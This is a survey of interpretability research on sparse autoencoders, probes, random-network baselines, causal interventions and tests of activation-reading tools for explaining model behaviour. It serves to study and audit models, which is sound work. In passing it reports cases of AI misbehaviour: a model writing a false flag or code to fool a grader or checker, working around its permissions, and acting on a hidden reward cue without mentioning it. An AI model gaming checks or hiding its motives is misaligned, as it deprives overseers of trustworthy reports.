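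The study compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had every weight redrawn at random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The second was the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third used Pythia's published weights from before training. The control was a trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh noise every time the token appeared, which destroys any consistent signal about the text.

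Heap and colleagues scored the features with automated interpretability. They gave Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B passages on which a feature was active, and it wrote an explanation of the feature. They then gave it passages with some tokens marked, and it predicted from the explanation alone whether the feature was active on those tokens. They calculated an AUROC from these predictions for 100 randomly chosen features per SAE.

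In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the interpretability scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how well the SAE reconstructs activations. The interpretability scores were also a poor way to detect bad SAEs. In the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active features at a time was visibly worse at reconstruction, yet its interpretability scores were similar.

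One feature from a fully random model was active on the token "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. Its label described nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Someone who saw only this label might conclude that the model represents authority, but the model had learned nothing and the feature was detecting a string of letters.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens (its entropy), which the usual scores don't measure. In the trained models the spread grew from earlier to later layers, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features, while in the random models it tended to stay low. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and also matched their explanations well.

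The average score is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, because its likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1 in the larger models. A well-explained feature that is active across many different words is much better evidence, because the random models rarely if ever produced one. Results from trained models alone would give no reason to prefer such a feature to the average score as evidence.

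Other comparisons found clearer differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues, in which interpretability scores distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones, and work by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The overlap between trained and random models was found with certain metrics on certain models, so a result from Pythia can't be applied to a frontier model without running the random-model baseline there.

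### What a random network still contains

The main reply to these results is that a random network still receives real text and can pass on much of the text's structure. Heap and colleagues give a simple version of the argument. Suppose an input vector x combines a few active features out of many, so that x = Dz plus a little noise, where D holds the features' directions and z lists how active each feature is. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus transformed noise. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still recover z.

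Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which seemed to make the data look even sparser in toy experiments. When Heap and colleagues passed plain Gaussian noise through a small random network, the outputs were almost as easy to describe with a few active features as the outputs from structured inputs. The features found in random transformers could therefore come from structure already in the language or from structure that a random network adds. Heap and colleagues don't settle which predominates.

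If the first source is the main one, the SAE's readout on a random model can be true. A feature that is active on the word "small" does detect that word, and a trained model may well have the same feature. But a high score doesn't establish that training produced the feature or that the model computes something interesting with it. Heap and colleagues state explicitly that they aren't claiming SAEs capture nothing extra from trained models.

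This reply defends the features but not the metric. A high interpretability score doesn't support a developer's claim about what a model learned when a random network scores the same, even if every label is accurate. The reply is also weak when a label describes something beyond the input, as with the feature for "Stark".

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Instead of scrambling the model, a researcher can leave it intact and scramble part of the tool. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs for the models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder holds a direction for each feature. They trained three handicapped versions:

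- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: random weights fix what each feature responds to, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and may move only as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

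If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has found the model's real features, a normally trained SAE should beat all three by a wide margin. The table shows results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy from the best single feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
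| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. The next column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature to detect a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers alter features to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving other facts unchanged. On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

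Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, because no single baseline does so on every measure. Across the models and layers they tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-feature accuracy and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs per condition, a non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two versions are equal.

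The least random version comes closest to matching the fully trained SAE. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by about 37 degrees, so it can have a component of 0.6 along something it learned. That is a large component in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. When the decoder is completely frozen, the causal editing score drops to 0.55. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve the other facts but never change the intended one. The frozen decoder keeps only about a quarter of the fully trained SAE's advantage over that baseline.

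At layer 19 of the same model, every version, including the fully trained SAE, had a causal editing score between 0.49 and 0.52. Doing nothing would score about as well. If a developer reported a score of 0.51 without that baseline, readers might mistake it for evidence of partial control over the model.

On single-feature accuracy, an SAE with a frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the fully trained SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs for this model have 73,728 features, so some will track almost any concept by chance. Finding one feature that matches a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE's directions are the right ones.

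Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test where they knew the right answer. They built 100-dimensional artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth (TopK) recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, which shows that the task was possible. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, so good reconstruction still did not mean that an SAE had found the true features. The artificial features were statistically independent, unlike real ones.

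Rare features matter most for safety. If misconduct is uncommon in the training text, a feature for it is among the rare ones that these SAEs missed. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves, and they suggest that a new design would have better evidence in its favour if it clearly beat the frozen baselines.

### The dead salmon

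Méloux and colleagues named their paper after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. According to the analysis, some regions of the salmon's brain predicted the emotions in the photographs. A brain scan is divided into a very large number of small volumes (voxels), and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. At a significance threshold of 0.1%, for example, 100,000 tests would produce about 100 false positives by chance.

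Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They ran 300 film reviews through a randomly initialized copy and averaged its activations over each review. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. This is probably because a random network still gives each word a fairly consistent vector, so the average contains information about which words occur. A probe can then learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

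They then applied the p-value formula to probes on trained models, using 20 random copies each time. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the difference grew in later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. In a third experiment, they probed the activations of Pythia-160M for the locations of places. The random copies in this experiment kept the trained embeddings, which already contain some geographical information, but the trained model clearly outperformed them by its final layers. The test has limited power with 20 copies, so the sentiment result doesn't show that trained BERT represents sentiment no better than a random network.

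Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a very low bar, and their larger proposal is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. A researcher would first specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. Written out, the best explanation e is the one that minimises

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the system's true answer to q, the answer to q that e predicts)

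where D measures the size of the error. An interpretability method uses a finite sample to estimate this best explanation, so researchers should report how uncertain the estimate is and test it against specific alternatives, just as they would with the effect of a drug.

Under this framework, several different explanations may have the same lowest error, in which case the question has no unique answer (statisticians call it non-identifiable). A correction like the one for the salmon can't solve this problem. If a model has two redundant routes to an answer, a description of either route alone can predict the answer perfectly, and more data of the same kind would never favour one over the other. Méloux and colleagues argue that most common interpretability questions are non-identifiable, and that this is why small changes of method so often change the result.

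The diagnosis is plausible, but the paper presents its framework as tentative. The experiments test only the comparison with random networks, on small models, and nobody has yet shown that the full approach would improve a safety assessment. For now, the most useful part of the framework is the requirement to state an alternative, because a claim such as "the model represents the grader" is hard to test until somebody says what the data would look like if the model did not represent it.

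### When the measurement itself is broken

A null baseline is also a measurement, and it can be wrong. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures that each produced a plausible number instead of an error message. They came from a research programme on how models represent morality and decide to refuse requests.

One measurement would have misleadingly suggested that refusal is unrelated to moral content in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. It computed how much of the length of the direction associated with refusal falls inside the small subspace that represents moral content. A low fraction would seem to show that the two are unrelated. But at the token just before the model's reply, directions already known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. Since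 known moral directions scored lower than random ones could, a low score for refusal was not evidence that it is unrelated to moral content.

Activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so a three-dimensional subspace captures a good part of any direction (roughly √(3/14.7), or 0.45). A positive control, a case where the answer is known to be yes, catches this. If the tool can't detect the known case at a given place in the model, it can't show that anything else is absent there.

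In other models, the null baseline itself failed. Researchers often draw random directions that match the spread of real activations, which is usually fairer than drawing them uniformly. But in Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounts for 59% of the variance, so nearly all such directions point the same way. The 95th percentile of the similarity between two random directions was 0.995, so even a genuine relation would have looked like chance. Researchers can detect this problem by checking the baseline's value before using it, then rescale every dimension to the same spread and recalculate the baseline. In one case, however, this repair gave the opposite answer to another reasonable repair.

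Reblitz-Richardson also split OLMo-3's refusal signal into contributions from the model's components. The contributions should have added up to the whole signal, a ratio of 1.0, but the ratio was 3.05. An automatic check passed this result because it only required a ratio of at least 0.90. OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the running total, and the calculation had left out that step. Including it gave a ratio of 0.9999 and raised the share of one type of component from 0.23 to 0.38. An upper limit of 1.10 on the ratio would have caught the error.

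Reblitz-Richardson pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction associated with harmfulness, and 23% of the model's replies switched between complying and refusing. This looked like evidence that the direction matters. A later experiment added the missing baseline, 20 random directions of the same strength. This time the harmfulness direction switched none of the replies, while the 95th percentile for the random directions was 61% at half strength and 83% at full strength. A large enough push in almost any direction can change what a model does, so a changed answer is evidence about a particular direction only if random pushes of the same size rarely have that effect.

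All this evidence comes from one research programme, and each of the six failures appeared in only one or two of the four models it studied. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the list contains only errors that somebody caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many went unnoticed. The cases show that such failures happen and that simple checks can find them, but not how common they are in published research.

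### What passing a randomization test establishes

If a readout disappears after scrambling, it depended on what the researcher scrambled, so it did not come entirely from the input, the architecture or the tool's own capacity. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a metric that passes this test. The metric scores an explanation by how well a simple predictor built from it reproduces the model's output. When the researchers shuffled the content of the explanations, the scores fell below zero, which is worse than always predicting the model's average output.

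A readout must pass the scrambling test to explain the model, but passing is not sufficient, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes about the tests for saliency maps. A readout that passes has passed a severe test of the claim that it depends on the scrambled part, but its label may still be wrong.

The value of passing a control test also depends on how closely the control resembles the real case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. A fully random shuffle of the labels would have left position as a possible explanation, so the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations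 at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the control probes in all 50 cases, by 0.28 on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compared a learned direction with random directions that matched the spread of the activations, and with directions fitted by the same procedure to shuffled labels. The shuffled labels were the stricter test, because fitting to them repeats the whole procedure without the real pattern to learn.

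A random network is a poor baseline for testing claims about intent. Suppose a verbalizer produces text about tricks and detection when applied to Claude Mythos Preview, but not when applied to a scrambled copy. This would show that the text depends on what Mythos Preview learned. It would not show that the model plans to deceive a grader, because the verbalizer might produce the same text for a trained model that has learned about graders but has no such plan. A better baseline would be a model that differs from the real one only in the property in question. Auditing games, in which investigators use SAEs and other tools to find a flaw that someone trained into a model, come closer to this.

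Even a strict baseline of this kind does not show whether the model uses what the tool has found. Méloux and colleagues cite experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered information that the model had inherited from its word embeddings and did not need for its task. Such information can disappear when the weights are scrambled, and can give a probe high selectivity, even if it has no effect on the model's answers.

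## From what a model represents to why it acts

Information in a model's activations is decodable if a tool can recover it, used if later steps of the computation depend on it, and decisive for a particular output if the output would have been different without it.

Suppose a small model decides whether to refuse a request, and its activation holds three numbers, each 0 or 1: d (the request is dangerous), w (the user has had a warning before) and f (the request is in French). The model refuses whenever d + w is at least 1. A probe can detect French perfectly by reading f, but the model doesn't use f to decide whether to refuse. It does use d. If a request is dangerous and the user has had no warning, d is also decisive, because setting it to 0 would make the model answer. If the request is dangerous and the user has had a warning, the model would still refuse after setting either d or w to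 0, so neither is decisive on its own.

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses the information a probe has found by removing that information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts their finding that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the information matters for the task.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets, whose correct structure can be computed exactly. Probes recovered the nesting depth (how many brackets are open at a given point) early in training, even on sequences unlike the training data. But removing the directions the probes had found had almost no effect on what the models did. This is good evidence that the models did not rely on those directions,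 though they might have held the same information in another form that a linear probe would miss.

Probes can also miss parts of a model that affect its behaviour, so a low probe score does not show that a part is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects changed the model's answer, even though probes recovered little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

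### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this hierarchy to interpretability. In their main example, y is whether a model refuses a request and h is its internal representation at some layer:

- Association: does h help to predict refusal? Formally, is p(y | h) different from p(y)?
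- Intervention: does changing h change how often the model refuses? This compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y), where "do" means that the researcher sets h to a new value h̃ and lets the rest of the computation run.
- Counterfactual: for one particular prompt that the model answered, would setting h to h̃ have made it refuse?

In the toy model, suppose no user has had a warning, and all the dangerous requests in the test data happen to be in French while the safe ones are in English. The associational claim is then true, because the number f predicts refusals perfectly, but the interventional claim is false, because setting f to 0 changes nothing.

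Joshi and colleagues use the hierarchy to compare what a method establishes with what people conclude from it. The table follows their analysis.

| Method | Level of evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Association | The property is decodable at this layer | Whether the model computes with it |
| SAE with labelled features | Association | A few active features can rebuild the activation, and a label predicts when its feature is active | Whether these are the model's own concepts, and what they cause |
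| Ablation (disabling a part) or activation patching | Intervention | Changing this part changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Whether it is the only mechanism, and whether it matters on other prompts |
| Steering (pushing the activation along a direction) | Intervention | The direction can control the behaviour | Whether the model's ordinary computation uses that direction for that concept |

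By the same standard, an NLA's description and an activation oracle's answer are associational evidence, however causal their wording.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use without meaning anything causal. Joshi and colleagues therefore call the mismatches potential gaps, not errors, but a reader who takes the stronger meaning will still be misled.

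They regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled data. A neural network is easier to study than a patient in one respect, because a researcher can rerun the same input with one activation changed and everything else fixed. But it is hard to know which change matches the claim. A researcher who wanted to find out whether Claude Mythos Preview would have written its false flag without any information about a checker would have to remove that information without changing what the model knew about macros, spreadsheets or the instructions, and nobody has shown how to do that.

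### Testing the tools on ordinary behaviour

A researcher can often change a prompt more cleanly than an activation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used prompt edits to test whether three activation-reading tools help to explain behaviour. AI agents read a transcript in which a model did something odd, then predicted whether a specified edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Some agents could also consult a tool. If the tool revealed the cause, those agents should have made better predictions than those without it.

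The questions came from an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

1. The target model answers several thousand prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question for recognising the behaviour, and this question stays fixed.
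3. An investigating agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses, and has another model count how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs roughly 10 to 15 of these experiments, including some that test rival explanations.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline keeps only the investigations with high scores.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names had misled it.

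Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a given edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points, labelled it false if the change was at most 15, and excluded the rest. The false claims are not easy to dismiss, because the investigating agent had considered them plausible enough to test. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, results that failed to replicate, and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

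These labels depend on counts of responses, not on the investigating agent's explanation, which may be partly wrong. This makes them unusually good ground truth for a question about causes, although a language model did the counting.

### No tool beat the transcript

The predictor in the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and the claim and gave a probability that the claim was true. In the tool conditions it could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with labelled features. It could read activations but not change them, because steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives the AUROC for each.

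| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's score considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls and tokens per call. At every setting, using a tool changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The tools did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

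These results don't rule out a very small benefit, but they make it unlikely that the tools failed only because of one badly chosen setting. All four researchers had worked on at least one of the tools they tested, so they had little reason to want this result.

### Text about the cause and the behaviour, but not the link

The tools did influence the agent's predictions. On the randomNum claim, for instance, the NLA's text described the model as probably generating an integer between min and max, which helped the agent see that the names were misleading Gemma. Other outputs made its predictions worse. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. But xqc is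 also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers. After reading them, the agent lowered its probability that the default mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

The description about a famous streamer may well be true of the activation, since a model that writes "xqc" probably represents what the name refers to, but it still gives the wrong cause of the model's behaviour.

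Karvonen and colleagues found that the NLA's outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, a judge model checked the NLA's text and found an explicit causal statement for 3 (0.6%). Reading the NLA's output at every token, instead of only at those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

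Weaker hints were more common. The judge found at least one supporting hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so a hint gives some evidence to someone who knows nothing else about the case. But the predictor had already read the transcript, and when Karvonen and colleagues added the hint rates to its predictions, the AUROC rose by only 0.001. The hints mostly repeated what the transcript already showed, so counting them as separate evidence would be a mistake.

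The absence of a causal statement also misled the predictor. When the NLA's output changed Opus's prediction, the new prediction was "this edit will have no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. The NLA's output hardly ever includes a causal statement even when a causal link exists, so the absence of such a statement is almost no evidence that the link is missing.

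Karvonen and colleagues can't tell whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it. If activations lack it, researchers would have to examine the model's weights or the connections between its parts, but if the tools fail to extract it, better training could help.

### Whether the result carries over to safety audits

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the tools might do better in an audit of a new model than in their test. The behaviours in CHIVE are mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. A more elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a more clearly defined representation. Audits also tend to focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the test.

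Audits often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it regarded a way around its permissions as legitimate. CHIVE doesn't test these claims directly, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that they usually suggest the belief affected what the model did. The finding about permissions, for example, is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the workaround illegitimate.

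The tools have also done well on models that researchers deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw. Narrow training of this kind tends to leave unusual content in the activations that has no source in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, the word may show up in the activations although nobody has mentioned it. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is often already in the prompt, and the investigator has to find out which of many visible details mattered. The earlier successes therefore apply better to an audit when the problem resembles a planted flaw than when it resembles a misleading parameter name, and an auditor may not know beforehand which kind of problem it is.

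Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether the tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses for other methods to test, which defenders sometimes say is the tools' purpose. They took four unusual behaviours whose causes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported finding with an NLA, wrote descriptions that left out the causes, and asked two older Claude models to guess them. For every behaviour, both models named the reported cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But if a model can list likely causes without any tool, the harder task is choosing between them, which is what CHIVE tests.

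The strongest reason for caution about these tools is that most case studies in system cards have no comparison with somebody who only reads the transcript, so nobody can say how much the tool added. Karvonen and colleagues still value the tools for providing evidence about internal states that other methods can't, but recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. That seems right for the Mythos Preview case, where a reader could have guessed from the prohibition and the false flag alone that the model was trying to mislead a checker.

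### Models trained to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the CHIVE experiments as training data. They showed a model its own transcript, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no correctly. They trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000.

On new claims from the pipeline, both trained models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. The training also helped on a different kind of task, in which the prompt contained a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the right answer, and the models had to say whether they would have answered differently without it. The next table shows how often each model said yes when the hint had changed its answer and when it had not. In the opinion task, the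 model judges who was at fault in a personal dispute after the user has given a view. The exam task uses multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Yes when the hint mattered | Yes when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion, before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, opinion, after training | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam, before training | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam, after training | 83% | 53% |
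| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion, after training | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam, before training | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam, after training | 45% | 1% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes nearly every time, so its answer carried almost no information. After training, a yes had a likelihood ratio of about 9 on the opinion task but only 1.6 on the exam task. The larger model almost never answered yes wrongly, so its yes is strong evidence, but it also answered no in most of the cases where the hint had mattered. Each task had only 150 cases where the hint had mattered and 150 where it had not, so the rates near zero are imprecise.

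A model could learn to make these predictions by examining its own internal state or by learning general patterns in its behaviour, as an outside observer might. To distinguish these possibilities, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then on identical data about Llama. In both cases the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself did, so they found no evidence that the models had privileged access to their own workings. The question remains unsettled because Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues found that the same two models did have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour on planted hints. But a yes from one of the trained models is best understood as a forecast, which people can check against the model's record, rather than a report of something it observed inside itself.

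Training on the pipeline's open-ended explanations gave worse results. The explanations helped weak models predict the target's behaviour, but misled strong ones with specific, confident and often wrong statements about edits.

### Steering with an edited description

In CHIVE, the predictor could only read activations. An NLA can also be used to change them, because its reconstructor turns text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to test whether an NLA's descriptions are causally connected to what the model does.

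In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited that description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and subtracted the first result from the second to get a direction Δ. They then changed the model's activation h at the line break:

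h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets how strong the push is relative to the size of the activation. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the steering succeeded roughly half the time, and some completions were garbled.

This intervention is evidence that the direction affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the NLA correctly identified a plan, because the edited description contains the word "mouse", and the push might make that word more likely in any context.

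The second test avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description at one token of the system prompt, averaged the resulting direction over five descriptions, and added it at that token only. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit does not name an odd number, so the increase is hard to explain as a push towards a particular word.

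The comparison with a random vector matters because Reblitz-Richardson found that pushes in random directions could change most of a model's decisions to comply or refuse. A stricter baseline would change an irrelevant detail in the same description, since the resulting direction would also come from the reconstructor.

The result shows that an NLA's text can correspond to something the model uses, at least on this prompt. But small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 gave even numbers in the first place, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface. The rhyme experiment also failed on Opus 4.6 when they replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text instead of adding a direction. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located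 the plan. An NLA's description may therefore have the right content even if it comes from a layer where that content does not have most of its effect.

### Several mechanisms can fit the same interventions

An intervention can be clean and repeatable and still show only that changing one part is sufficient to alter the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not show the part is necessary. In the toy model, setting w to 1 makes the model refuse, but the model also refuses dangerous requests from users who have had no warning. Researchers can narrow this down by testing both whether switching a part on produces the behaviour and whether switching it off prevents it. Switching off a part that the model uses may still not prevent the behaviour, because another part may take over.

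There may also be no unique account of the mechanism. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Both procedures give the same output for every input, and looking inside the network doesn't always help to choose between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on networks small enough for researchers to list every competing explanation. Several circuits (sets of connected parts) reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also perfectly passed a demanding causal test, in which researchers swap internal values between runs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Even one of these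 algorithms could match several subspaces of the activations equally well.

These are tiny networks. Fewer explanations might fit a large model because it has to handle more varied inputs, but a large model also has many more places where an explanation could fit. Until somebody has compared alternatives, a successful intervention is much better evidence that an explanation fits than that it is the right one.

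*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an imagined model to show why the difference can matter for behaviour. The model translates English into Spanish, which marks "doctor" as masculine or feminine. In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron (a single unit of the network) determines whether the translation is masculine. It might respond to doctors, in which case the model chooses gender by profession, or to men, in which case the model only expresses a gender that the text gives. On data like the training set, both interpretations fit every observation and every intervention on the neuron. They make different predictions about a female doctor and about a man who is not a doctor, so testing the model on a sentence about either would show which interpretation is right.

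Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge an interpretation partly by whether it predicts behaviour on new inputs. They also note that many interventions affect several behaviours at once, or work on one prompt and fail on a similar one. Testing an explanation only on the prompts used to find it is therefore a weak test. This is a serious problem when two explanations predict the same behaviour in every case a developer has tested but different behaviour in the conditions the developer cares about most.

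### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal structure reveals how it will behave on a new kind of input. They trained 270 small transformers, of one to three layers, to classify sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data. Under the counting rule, a sequence is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could classify them all correctly using either rule.

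The test used sequences such as "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar data, but they split into distinct groups on the new sequences. Most followed one of the two rules, while a small group used only the first bracket.

Li and colleagues then examined attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws information from. Using only familiar data, they looked for heads that tracked the points where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new sequences. This held separately for two-layer and three-layer models, so differences in depth alone do not explain it. They found a similar pattern in 79 small language models that turned statements into questions, where the choice was again between a simple rule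 and one based on sentence structure.

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, which erased the pattern. For one type of head, which consistently attended to violations of the rule, the models became worse at applying the rule to new sequences, as expected. For a second type, whose attention depended on how the sequence ended, the models became better at it. Heads of the second type helped predict that a model would follow the rule, even though they made it worse at doing so. In the question-forming models, erasing the pattern had essentially no effect on behaviour on new sentences.

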